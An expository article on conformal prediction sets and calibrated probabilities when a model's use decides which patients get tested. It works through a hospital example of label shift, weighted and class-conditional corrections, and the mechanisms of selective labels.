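# Coverage and calibration guarantees when a model's use changes who gets tested

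## Prediction sets, calibration and the cases that get tested

Conformal prediction and calibration both give a predictive model's uncertainty a meaning that can be checked. A conformal method replaces the model's single best guess with a prediction set, a list of labels meant to contain the true one with a stated probability, such as 90%. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% chance of disease turn out to have it. Both methods work with any model, however opaque, but they need labelled cases, meaning past cases whose true outcome someone has established. Those cases must resemble the ones the model will be used on next.

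Using a model can change which cases get tested, so that they no longer resemble the cases the model is applied to. A patient with a low predicted risk may never receive the test that would show whether the prediction was right, and a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. The observed outcomes then come from cases selected partly on the model's predictions, and a guarantee checked on those cases may hold only for them.

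### How split conformal prediction works

The most widely used version of the method is split conformal prediction, named for the way it splits the data. One part trains the model, and the other, the calibration data, is held out to set a threshold. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the procedure in roughly these steps.

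1. Choose a nonconformity score, a number for how badly a candidate label fits a case according to the model. A common choice is one minus the model's probability for that label, so a label with probability 95% scores 0.05.
2. Score each of the n calibration cases with its true label, and sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
3. Pick an error rate α (0.1 for a 90% target) and find the score at rank ceiling((n+1)(1−α)), where "ceiling" means rounding up to a whole number. That score is the threshold.
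4. For a new case, score every possible label and put into the prediction set each label that scores at or below the threshold.

With very few calibration cases, the rank in step 3 can exceed n, and the prediction set then has to contain every label. At a 90% target, this happens whenever n is below nine.

The prediction set is guaranteed to contain the new case's true label with probability at least 1−α. The proof requires only that the data be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case together does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite list.

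If the scoring rule is fixed in advance, exchangeable cases have exchangeable scores. The n calibration scores and the score that the new case's true label would receive make n+1 scores in total. The new score is still unknown, but if no two scores tie, by symmetry it is equally likely to hold any rank from smallest to largest. With k = ceiling((n+1)(1−α)), it is therefore among the k smallest with probability exactly k/(n+1). This probability is at least 1−α because k is at least (n+1)(1−α), and ties can only raise it.

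Step 3 computes the threshold from the n calibration scores, without the new one. This does no harm, because the new score is among the k smallest of all n+1 exactly when it does not exceed the k-th smallest calibration score. Both conditions mean that fewer than k calibration scores lie below the new score. The true label therefore enters the set in exactly the cases that the rank argument counts. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove this step as a separate lemma in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* and build several versions of the coverage theorem on it.

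The argument does not depend on the quality of the model. A poor model produces large sets, and Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are pure noise, the sets are random selections of labels, large enough to achieve the required coverage. The argument depends entirely on symmetry between the new case and the calibration cases. If some kinds of case are more likely than others to enter the calibration data, the new case is no longer equally likely to have any rank, and the first step of the proof fails.

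The probability in the theorem is also an average over possible calibration samples, but a hospital or a bank has only one. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if cases are independent and their scores never tie, the coverage from a particular sample of n cases has a variance of about α(1−α)/(n+2) around the target. At a 90% target, the standard deviation is about three percentage points with 100 calibration cases and about one with 1,000.

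### A thousand patients, all of them tested

The running example is an invented hospital that sees 1,000 patients who may have a certain disease and gives each of them a definitive test. A model sorts the patients into three risk tiers, and the share of sick patients in each tier equals the model's predicted risk. The score is one minus the model's probability of the label.

| Tier | Patients | Risk | Sick | Healthy | Score of "healthy" | Score of "sick" |
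|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | 5% | 30 | 570 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Middle | 300 | 30% | 90 | 210 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| High | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The calibration list contains one number for each patient, the score of that patient's true label. In increasing order, the list has 570 scores of 0.05 (the healthy patients in the low tier), 80 of 0.20, 210 of 0.30, 90 of 0.70, 20 of 0.80 and 30 of 0.95. The running totals are 570, 650, 860, 950, 970 and 1,000.

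For a 90% target, the rank is ceiling(1,001 × 0.9) = ceiling(900.9) = 901. The 901st score belongs to one of the 90 sick patients in the middle tier, so the threshold is 0.70. Comparing each label's score with 0.70 gives the sets.

| Tier | Prediction set | Patients whose true label is in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Low | {healthy} | 570 of 600 |
| Middle | {healthy, sick} | 300 of 300 |
| High | {sick} | 80 of 100 |
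| Everyone | | 950 of 1,000 |

Coverage among everyone is 0.6 × 95% + 0.3 × 100% + 0.1 × 80% = 95%. It will be the same among future patients if they arrive in the same proportions and with the same risks.

The target was 90%, and the extra five points come from ties. Ninety patients share the score of 0.70, so a threshold has to include all of them or none. The next lower threshold, 0.30, would cover only 860 patients, or 86%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n+1) plus the probability that the new case's score ties with another. Breaking ties at random would remove the surplus, but practitioners usually don't do this.

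### Coverage among the sick and among the healthy

The 95% is marginal coverage, an average over all patients regardless of their condition. Among the same 1,000 people, coverage is lower for the sick than for the healthy. Of the 800 healthy patients, 780 (97.5%) have "healthy" in their set. Of the 200 sick patients, 170 (85%) have "sick" in theirs. The other 30 sick patients are in the low tier, with sets that contain only "healthy".

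These two figures are class-conditional coverage, the coverage among cases that share a true label. Marginal coverage is their average, weighted by class size, so a small change in a large class can offset a large opposite change in a small one. Here coverage is 2.5 points above 95% for healthy patients and 10 points below it for sick patients, and there are four healthy patients for every sick one, so the differences cancel (2.5 × 4 = 10). The rarer a class is, the further its coverage can fall without changing marginal coverage.

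In a real example from chemistry, *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, 2026) used the same score and the same 90% target to predict whether compounds cross from the blood into the brain. Overall coverage was 90.2%, but it was 98.1% for the common class and 64.8% for the rare class, which made up 23% of the compounds. On a dataset that labels compounds by whether they failed clinical trials for toxicity, the failures made up 8% of the compounds and their coverage was only 4.2%. These small benchmark datasets illustrate the arithmetic better than they measure how often the problem occurs in practice. Medical images show a similar pattern. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that on a collection of skin-lesion photographs, the sets met their overall target, but coverage fell below the target for melanoma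 and exceeded it for ordinary moles.

The standard remedy is to run the procedure separately for each class, which *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) describes as splitting the calibration data by label and finding a threshold for each part. The rank argument then applies within each class, so coverage reaches the target among the sick and among the healthy.

The hospital can try this. Among the 200 sick patients, the rank is ceiling(201 × 0.9) = 181, and the 181st score is 0.95. Among the 800 healthy patients, the rank is ceiling(801 × 0.9) = 721, and the 721st score is 0.30. The 0.95 threshold puts "sick" in every set. All 200 sick patients and 97.5% of the healthy ones now get sets that contain their true label, but the low and middle tiers both receive {healthy, sick}, and the average set grows from 1.3 labels to 1.9. The guarantee is better, but the output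 is close to useless for most patients, because only the 100 in the high tier get a set with a single label.

Class-conditional calibration also needs about 1/α calibration cases in a class, roughly ten at a 90% target, before it can ever leave that class's label out of a prediction set. That many cases may be hard to find for rare diseases, and harder still if the hospital wants the guarantee for each combination of disease, sex and skin colour. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* proposes pooling classes into clusters, which eases the shortage but loosens the guarantee for each single class.

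Calibrating within each group can again guarantee coverage for a few groups fixed in advance, such as the three tiers. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when features vary continuously, no useful method can guarantee coverage for each individual patient's features. A method that guarantees coverage at every exact feature value, whatever the distribution of the data, must include each possible label, right or wrong, with probability at least 1−α.

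### Calibrated probabilities

A model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated if, for every value v that the model outputs, the share of positive cases among those with output v is v. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give a weather example in which it rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast of rain. The hospital's model is perfectly calibrated because 30 of the 600 cases with output 5% are positive, as are 90 of the 300 with output 30% and 80 of the 100 with output 80%.

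A model that gave every patient a 20% risk would also be calibrated, since 200 of the 1,000 are sick, even though it would not distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. Calibration is an average over the population. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease model that is calibrated overall but wrong for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to change the average much.

Calibration also doesn't guarantee class-conditional coverage. The probabilities in the running example were correct in every tier, yet coverage among the sick was still 85%. The two kinds of guarantee meet different needs, and Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, treat them as complementary. With two labels, there are only four possible prediction sets (neither label, either one alone, or both), and a calibrated probability would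 be more useful to a doctor who keeps receiving "both". With hundreds of labels, the guarantees for calibration weaken, and a short list of labels becomes more attractive.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, the average absolute gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency. Even with a label for every case, this error is hard to certify. If a model's outputs vary continuously, almost no two cases share an output, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no upper bound on the error can be valid for all distributions and also shrink towards zero as data accumulate. Analysts therefore group the outputs into bins. They can certify that the binned error is small, but the unbinned error may still be large, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin.

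Calibration does offer a sound basis for acting on a threshold. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, getting wet is nine times as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing, and someone with a calibrated forecast does best to take the umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is at least 10%. By the same calculation, a doctor for whom a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless test would test every patient whose predicted risk is at least 10%. In the running example, that means testing the middle and high tiers. The 600 patients in the low tier would not be tested, and nobody would learn which 30 of them were sick.

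### Tested, untested, everyone

X stands for a patient's recorded features, Y for the patient's true label (1 for sick, 0 for healthy), and S for whether the hospital tests the patient (1 if it does, 0 if not). Every patient has a Y, but the hospital's records contain it only when S = 1.

Any statement about coverage therefore has to name its population: the tested, the untested or everyone. The three are linked by a weighted average.

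coverage among everyone = P(S = 1) × coverage among the tested + P(S = 0) × coverage among the untested

The hospital can count the patients it tested and check coverage among them, but it cannot compute coverage among the untested patients because it has no labels for them.

Selective labels are outcomes observed only for the cases an earlier decision selected. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) lists the standard settings: a lender sees repayment or default only on loans it makes, a court sees whether a defendant returns without reoffending only if it grants bail, and an employer sees job performance only from the people it hires. In medicine the problem has an older name, verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart attacks and related emergencies from electrocardiograms, traces it to Begg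 and Greenes, who showed in 1983 that estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be wrong when only selected patients receive the definitive examination.

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite a 2019 estimate that over 60% of the US population lives where courts use risk assessment tools. The data for judging a new tool usually come from the decisions it is supposed to improve on. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, treats this difficulty as central to evaluation in such settings.

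How much anyone can infer about the untested depends on how the selection works, and three terms describe that.

The testing probability, or propensity, P(S = 1 | X = x), is the chance that a case with features x has its label observed. Overlap, or positivity, requires this probability to be above zero for every kind of case. A stricter form requires it to be at least some fixed positive minimum.

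Labels are missing at random if selection depends only on the recorded features X, so that sick and healthy patients with the same X are equally likely to be tested. This condition fails if a doctor orders a test because a patient looks grey but doesn't record that, or if a judge relies on something said in the courtroom that isn't in the records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data determine the quantities of interest if labels are missing at random and strict overlap holds. When the judge sees more than the records contain, the paper gives partial identification results, which narrow the answer to a range.

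Missing at random can hold without overlap. A hospital that tests everyone in the middle and high tiers and nobody in the low tier satisfies missing at random, because the recorded tier alone determines who is tested. It violates overlap, since the 600 patients in the low tier have zero chance of a test.

Both conditions held trivially in the calculation above because every patient had a testing probability of one. The threshold of 0.70, the three prediction sets and the 95% figure all came from the complete list of 1,000 scores. If the model's score instead decides who is tested, most of the high tier gets labels and little of the low tier does. The patients are the same and the model's probabilities are still correct, but the hospital can now sort only the scores of the patients it tested. What threshold will it find, and what will coverage be among tested patients, untested patients and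 all 1,000?

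## Label shift and the corrections that assume it

If the hospital tests mostly the patients its model rates as high-risk, the disease will be more common among tested patients than among patients overall. Statisticians have corrections for changes in how common a disease is, but these assume label shift, meaning that the frequency of each label changes while the features of cases with a given label keep the same distribution. Selective testing usually violates that assumption, but an outbreak can satisfy it, so an outbreak is a better example for showing how the corrections work.

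### A disease becomes commoner

Let p be the source distribution, which produced the calibration data, and q the target distribution, which produces the new cases. Label shift means that q(y) differs from p(y), but q(x | y) = p(x | y) for every label y. Covariate shift means that q(x) differs from p(x), but q(y | x) = p(y | x).

In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia model trained on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of the patients had the disease. In January the same model predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. If an outbreak is the cause, there are more pneumonia patients, but their X-rays look as they did in August. Covariate shift would be the wrong description, because a patient with a cough is now more likely to have pneumonia. They associate label shift with problems where the label causes the features,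 as diseases cause symptoms, and covariate shift with problems where the features cause the label. If an unobserved variable affects both the label and the features, neither assumption holds.

Suppose an outbreak raises the share of sick patients at the example hospital from 20% to 60%. Among sick patients, 15% still fall in the low tier, 45% in the middle and 40% in the high. Among healthy patients, the shares are still 71.25%, 26.25% and 2.5%. The next 1,000 patients then include 600 who are sick (90 low, 270 middle and 240 high) and 400 who are healthy (285 low, 105 middle and 10 high).

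| Tier | Patients before | Patients now | Risk before | Risk now, label shift | Risk now, covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | 375 | 5% | 24% | 5% |
| Middle | 300 | 375 | 30% | 72% | 30% |
| High | 100 | 250 | 80% | 96% | 80% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 60% | 33% |

The last column describes a different event that produces the same tier counts. More high-risk patients arrive, but the risk within each tier stays the same. The hospital's records look identical in the two cases until it tests someone, even though 600 patients are sick in one case and about 331 in the other.

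### Why the old sets and probabilities fail

If the prediction sets are fixed, label shift doesn't change class-conditional coverage, because the sets depend only on features and the distribution of features within each class stays the same. Marginal coverage changes because it averages coverage across the classes in their new proportions. The hospital's sets covered 85% of the sick and 97.5% of the healthy, so coverage among everyone in the outbreak is 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 97.5% = 90%, down from 95%.

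The hospital stayed at its target only because tied scores had given it five extra points of coverage. With a target of 85%, its threshold would have been 0.30, and both the low and middle tiers would have received {healthy}. The sets would then have covered 97.5% of the healthy but only 40% of the sick, so overall coverage would have fallen from 86% before the outbreak to 63% during it.

A shift towards the better-covered class would raise coverage instead. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that if a model separates the classes almost perfectly, coverage may barely fall however the class proportions change.

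Calibrated probabilities fail more directly, because the model still gives low-tier patients a 5% risk when 24% of them are now sick. A doctor who tests at a predicted risk of 10% or more would still skip that tier and would miss 90 sick patients per 1,000 instead of 30. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), raising the assumed share of malignant cases from 5% to 70% increased the share of biopsy recommendations that were correct from 29% to 95%. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) explains that developers need to handle a changed prevalence when they recalibrate, choose a decision rule and measure performance. It also lists biased sample selection among the common causes of such changes.

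### Weighting cases by their label

Podkopaev and Ramdas correct both kinds of output with one weight per label, w(y) = q(y)/p(y). In the outbreak, w(sick) = 0.6/0.2 = 3 and w(healthy) = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Every label that occurs in the target must also occur in the source, or computing its weight would mean dividing by zero.

For prediction sets, the weights replace the simple count of calibration scores. If case i has score rᵢ and true label Yᵢ, the threshold for candidate label y is the smallest score t at which

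total w(Yᵢ) over cases with rᵢ ≤ t ≥ (1−α) × [total w(Yⱼ) over all calibration cases + w(y)].

The extra term w(y) is the new case's own weight, which depends on its unknown label, so each candidate label y needs its own threshold. If the calibration scores have too little total weight, the threshold for y becomes the largest possible score, and every prediction set includes y.

The proof adapts the rank argument, in which exchangeability makes the new case equally likely to have any of the n+1 scores. Under label shift, the probability that it has a given score is proportional to the weight of that score's label.

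The hospital can apply this to its original 1,000 scores.

| Score | Cases | Weight of each | Running total of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 570 healthy | 0.5 | 285 |
| 0.20 | 80 sick | 3 | 525 |
| 0.30 | 210 healthy | 0.5 | 630 |
| 0.70 | 90 sick | 3 | 900 |
| 0.80 | 20 healthy | 0.5 | 910 |
| 0.95 | 30 sick | 3 | 1,000 |

At an 85% target, the running total must reach 0.85 × 1,003 ≈ 853 for "sick" and 0.85 × 1,000.5 ≈ 850 for "healthy". Both thresholds are therefore 0.70. The middle tier now gets both labels, and coverage among everyone in the outbreak rises from 63% to 90%.

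If the weights are exactly right and label shift holds, coverage among target cases is at least 1−α for any number of calibration cases.

The correction for probabilities follows from Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each label by that label's weight, then rescales the results so they sum to one. For the low tier, this gives (3 × 0.05)/(3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.24, the correct new risk. With two labels, this is the same as multiplying the odds of disease by w(sick)/w(healthy), which is 6 here.

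In practice the old probabilities are estimates too. Podkopaev and Ramdas group the model's outputs into bins, measure the label frequencies in each bin and reweight the frequencies. They bound the error by two terms, one for errors in the source frequencies and one for errors in the weights. The first term grows with the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero weight. With the outbreak's ratio of 6, the bound allows the error in a bin, summed over labels, to be up to 12 times its size on the source, even if the weights are perfect.

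### Estimating the new prevalence without new labels

A hospital in an outbreak doesn't know that 60% of its patients are sick. Black Box Shift Estimation, a method from Lipton and colleagues, estimates that share from labelled source cases and the model's predictions for unlabelled target cases.

Suppose the model predicts the likelier label for each patient. It then calls only the high tier sick. On the source data, that includes 80 of the 200 sick patients (40%) and 20 of the 800 healthy ones (2.5%). The prediction depends only on features, so under label shift these two rates stay the same. If ρ is the unknown share of sick patients in the target,

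share called sick = 0.40 × ρ + 0.025 × (1 − ρ).

In the outbreak, the model classifies 250 of the 1,000 patients as sick. Solving for ρ gives (0.25 − 0.025)/(0.40 − 0.025) = 0.60. Dividing the new class shares by the old ones gives weights of 3 for sick patients and 0.5 for healthy ones. Counting the model's positive predictions would have put the prevalence at 25%.

Epidemiologists have long used the same calculation to correct prevalence estimates for an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it from the test's sensitivity and specificity. The formula fails if the model classifies healthy patients as sick at the same rate as sick patients, because the denominator becomes zero.

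With K labels, the calculation becomes a system of K linear equations, Cw = μ. Entry (i, j) of the confusion matrix C is the share of source cases with prediction i and true label j, and μ lists the share of target cases that get each prediction. The system has a unique solution if C is invertible, which requires the model's predictions to distinguish the labels but allows the model to be biased or badly calibrated.

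A weak model makes the estimate noisy. If the hospital had only 100 outbreak patients, the share called sick would have a standard error of about 4.3 percentage points. Dividing by 0.375 raises the standard error of the prevalence estimate to about 11.5 points, even if the two source rates are known exactly. Small samples can also produce negative weights, which Lipton and colleagues set to zero when they retrain a model.

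Unlabelled data also allow a partial check on label shift. Under label shift, a prevalence of 60% implies 375 patients in the low tier and 375 in the middle one, and the hospital can compare these numbers with its actual counts. Lipton and colleagues propose a general version that reweights the source cases and compares their features with those in the target. A mismatch is evidence against label shift, but a match does little to confirm it, since the covariate shift in the first table gives the same tier counts.

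Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a general form of this limit in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. If nothing restricts the shift, even unlimited unlabelled target data cannot determine the threshold each class needs. Two populations can look identical without labels and still need different thresholds. Any method that covers every class in both must therefore produce unnecessarily large sets in one of them.

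### How well estimated weights work

Podkopaev and Ramdas first tested their correction on simulated data with three overlapping classes. The class shares were 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 in the source and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 in the target, so the weights were 3, 1/3 and 5/3. Over 1,000 repetitions, ordinary conformal sets missed the intended coverage, while weighted sets reached it with either the true weights or weights estimated by Black Box Shift Estimation.

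Their second test used white wines with quality ratings of 5, 6 or 7, resampled so that the class shares moved from 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. It had only about 100 calibration cases. True weights again brought coverage close to the target. Estimated weights did slightly worse, but still better than no correction. *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) reports the same pattern for numerical outcomes. Ordinary conformal prediction lost coverage, and weights from several estimation methods restored it.

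The guarantee is weaker for estimated weights than for known ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove only that coverage is at least 1−α in the limit, as the data for estimating the weights grow, provided the estimates converge to the true weights. Their proof also requires that the running total of weight not fall exactly at the target level. The hospital's total comes very close to a 90% target, because scores up to 0.70 carry 900 of the 1,000 units of weight. A tiny error in the estimated prevalence therefore determines whether the threshold is 0.70 or 0.80.

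Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, measured coverage in small samples. When they estimated the weights from 100 labelled source cases and 100 unlabelled target cases, coverage fell below the 90% target even though the estimates were right on average. To correct this, they put a confidence interval around every entry of the confusion matrix and every predicted share, keep all the weights compatible with those intervals, and use the largest threshold that any of these weights would give. If the true weights are among them with probability at least 1−δ, coverage is at least 1−α−δ for any sample size.

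That guarantee still requires label shift. When Li, Han and Ma used driving images from Singapore as the source and Boston as the target, coverage was below 90% even with the true label weights, which suggests that the images within each class differed too. Their cautious thresholds gave coverage above 90%, but more data would weaken this protection because the extra margin shrinks as the sample grows. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Bayes under Continuous Label Shift*, likewise warns that allowing for a wider range of label shifts cannot correct for a violation of the assumption.

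### A separate threshold for each class

Label-conditional conformal prediction needs no weights. It calibrates each class separately, as the hospital did earlier with thresholds of 0.95 for "sick" and 0.30 for "healthy". Under label shift, new sick patients are still exchangeable with the sick patients in the calibration data, and the same is true of healthy patients. Coverage is therefore at least 1−α in each class, and so also overall, whatever the new prevalence. This guarantee is exact in finite samples, unlike the one for estimated weights.

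In the outbreak, the sets from these thresholds average 1.75 labels and cover 99% of everyone. Weighted sets with the same 90% target would average 1.63 labels and cover 91% of everyone.

How much larger label-conditional sets are, with their separate threshold for each class, depends on the data. In the three-class simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that they were larger when the class proportions stayed the same. When the proportions changed, the weighted method produced sets of about the same average size as the label-conditional ones. Cutting the calibration data from about 350 cases to 100 made the label-conditional sets larger.

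Han and colleagues tested separate thresholds on shifts that change more than the class proportions. On corrupted photographs from 100 classes, separate thresholds raised coverage in the worst class from 39% to 67% and the average set size from 2.6 labels to 3.6. When the researchers calibrated on sketches and tested on photographs from 345 classes, the average set grew from 4.9 labels to 13.9. Coverage in the worst class improved, but average coverage over the weakest tenth of classes fell from 87% to 78%. Under pure label shift, separate thresholds kept coverage close to the target in every class the researchers checked.

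### Evidence from tissue images and patient triage

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* reports experiments on tissue images that applied no correction for label shift. The researchers trained tumour classifiers on images from three clinics and calibrated the prediction sets on 1,000 held-out images. Coverage met its target on further images from those clinics, but fell short when the researchers resampled the same images to change the share of each label, and on images from two other clinics. Resampling by label creates label shift by construction, whereas a new clinic may also prepare or scan its slides differently.

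The study recommends weighting or resampling the calibration data when the change in label frequencies is known, for example from past patient records. For the new clinics, the researchers restored coverage by recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from those sites. They also warn that with two classes, a method can reach 90% coverage by giving 90% of patients both labels and the other 10% a single wrong one.

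*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines prediction sets used to decide which patients a doctor reviews. The models predict whether a patient with lung cancer will die within 24 months. In the source group, 60% of the 420 patients died within that time, compared with 28 of the 123 patients (23%) in the target group. The triage rule releases a patient without review if the prediction set contains only "no event" and sends everyone else to a doctor.

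The audit covered two models, one using clinical data and the other using features computed from scans. It repeatedly split the target group into 31 patients for correcting the predicted risks, 31 for setting the conformal threshold and 61 for evaluation. The correction multiplies every patient's predicted odds of death by one constant, chosen so that the average predicted risk matches the death rate among the first 31. The label-shift formula for two classes has the same form, but the audit's constant is fitted to observed deaths and the method doesn't require label shift.

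| Rule, 90% target | Clinical model: sent to review | Clinical model: deaths released | Scan model: sent to review | Scan model: deaths released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, no correction | 100% | 0% | 47.8% | 41.1% |
| One threshold, corrected risks | 42.5% | 39.0% | 47.8% | 41.0% |
| Separate threshold for each class | 95.6% | 1.7% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| Label-shift conformal prediction | 100% | 0% | 8.0% | 84.5% |

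"Deaths released" is the percentage of patients who died within 24 months after the rule had released them without review. For the clinical model, the correction cut the review workload by more than half, and marginal coverage fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%. But coverage among the patients who died fell from 100% to 61%. The threshold was calibrated on all patients, most of whom survived, so the rule released the patients who later died but had low risk scores. At a death rate of 22.8%, a marginal guarantee of 90% ensures only 56% coverage among those who die (1 − 0.10/0.228).

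These figures come from one small retrospective group, and the 39% had a standard deviation of about 21 points across splits, so they are better evidence of how the failure happens than of how often to expect it. The scan model is still a useful warning because, with it, the method designed for label shift released most of the patients who went on to die.

Separate thresholds kept such releases rare mainly by sending nearly everyone to review. The 31 calibration patients included seven deaths on average, but at a 90% target, at least nine are needed before "death" can be left out of any prediction set. With 61 calibration patients, only 1% of splits had fewer than nine deaths, but the rule still sent 85% of patients to a doctor.

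## Why selective testing is usually not label shift

An outbreak changes how many patients are sick, whereas selective testing changes only which patients' labels the hospital has. The hospital then wants to apply a threshold or risk estimate from the tested patients (the source) to all patients (the target). Whether the label-shift corrections apply depends on how the hospital chose whom to test.

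### Three testing rules

Let s(x, y) be the chance that the hospital tests a patient with features x and true label y. Bayes' rule then relates the distribution of tested patients to that of all patients in two ways.

P(x | y, S = 1) = P(x | y) × s(x, y) / P(S = 1 | y)

P(y | x, S = 1) = P(y | x) × s(x, y) / P(S = 1 | x)

In the top line, the denominator is the average of s(x, y) over all patients with label y, and label shift holds if the ratio is always one. In the bottom line, the denominator is the average of s(x, y) over all patients with features x, and covariate shift holds if the ratio is always one.

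**Testing by label.** If s depends only on y, it equals P(S = 1 | y) and the top ratio is one. The tested sick then have the same feature distribution as all the sick, which is true label shift. The risk at given features still changes, because this rule multiplies the odds of disease by s(sick)/s(healthy) in every tier. A hospital can hardly follow such a rule, since it would have to know the label before ordering the test, but researchers can when they pick from cases that already have labels. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) selects calibration cases with a probability that depends only on how frequent their label is, and its weights account for this selection.

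When the hospital chooses whom to test by the model's score, s depends only on the features x, so the bottom ratio is one. Patients with given features have the same risk whether or not the hospital tests them. This is covariate shift, and the labels are missing at random. The top ratio becomes s(x)/P(S = 1 | y), which exceeds one where the hospital tests patients with features x more often than it tests patients with label y overall. High-scoring patients are therefore over-represented among both the sick and the healthy patients it tests.

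**Testing on unrecorded information.** Suppose a doctor also uses information u, which is missing from x, to decide whom to test. Then s(x, y) is the average of P(S = 1 | x, u) over u among patients with features x and label y. If u is related to the label among patients with the same features, this average depends on both x and y, and in general neither ratio is one. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* shows that, as a result, patients with identical electrocardiograms can have a higher risk if tested than if not.

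The unrecorded variable need not be related to the disease. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) considers a model that predicts a tumour's volume from a CT scan, whose appearance also depends on the dose of contrast agent. Even if dose and tumour size are unrelated overall, different combinations of dose and size could produce the same image, so among patients with the same image, the dose is informative about the tumour. Selecting scans by dose would therefore change the relation between image and volume, but discarding noisy images would not, because noise is visible in the image.

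*Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) set out these cases for machine learning, along with the harmless one in which selection depends on neither the features nor the label. Zadrozny thought selection by features was the most important case in practice, but noted that the features must then include every variable that affects selection, even those irrelevant to the prediction. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) proves that if every example has some chance of selection, covariate shift holds only when selection and label are independent given the features.

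Label shift and covariate shift can coincide. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) gives an example in which the two classes occupy separate ranges of a single feature. The feature then determines the label, so selecting by label also selects by feature. A hospital with such a feature would have little need for the diagnostic test, because it could infer the label from the feature.

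### One prevalence, three mechanisms

Suppose the example hospital now tests every patient in the middle and high tiers and a random one in ten from the low tier. On average it tests 60 patients from the low tier, 300 from the middle and 100 from the high, for a total of 460. Of these, 3 + 90 + 80 = 173 are sick, which is 37.6%, compared with 20% of all patients.

The other two rules can produce the same totals. Testing 86.5% of the sick and 35.9% of the healthy, regardless of tier, also gives 173 sick patients among 460 tested. A doctor guided partly by who looks unwell gets the same totals by testing the whole high tier, 240 patients from the middle tier (78 of them sick) and 120 from the low tier (15 of them sick).

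| | Everyone | Tested by label | Tested by score | Tested on unrecorded information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 460 | 460 | 460 |
| Share who are sick | 20% | 37.6% | 37.6% | 37.6% |
| Risk in the low tier | 5% | 11.3% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Risk in the middle tier | 30% | 50.8% | 30% | 32.5% |
| Risk in the high tier | 80% | 90.6% | 80% | 80% |
| Low tier's share of the sick | 15% | 15% | 1.7% | 8.7% |
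| Low tier's share of the healthy | 71.3% | 71.3% | 19.9% | 36.6% |

The prevalence row doesn't distinguish the mechanisms. Testing by label preserves the last two rows, testing by score preserves the three risks, and the doctor's rule preserves neither. Under testing by score, the low tier's share of the sick falls from 15% to 1.7% (3 of 173), so the label shift assumption fails.

Prevalence among labelled patients can also fall. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) simulates a population in which older patients have a higher risk of the outcome but are less likely to be labelled. The outcome is therefore rarer among labelled patients than in the whole population, although the risk at any given age is the same in both groups.

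Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, used simulations to compare selection by features with selection by label. They gave a perfectly calibrated model 10,000 cases at a time and hid some of the labels. The model's true sensitivity, the share of positive cases it identifies, was 75%. Sensitivity among the labelled cases was 63% when hard-to-predict cases were more likely to keep their labels, and 85% when easy cases were. Calibration looked perfect both times. When one class was twice as likely as the other to keep its labels, sensitivity was estimated correctly but the calibration plots were wrong. The model appeared to overestimate risk if negative cases were favoured and underestimate it if positive cases were.

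Under label shift, a medical test's sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) would stay the same as prevalence changed. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) reports that a test developed where disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where disease is rarer. The example hospital shows this pattern when it treats "middle or high tier" as a positive result. Sensitivity falls from 98.3% among the tested to 85% among everyone, while specificity rises from 19.9% to 71.3%.

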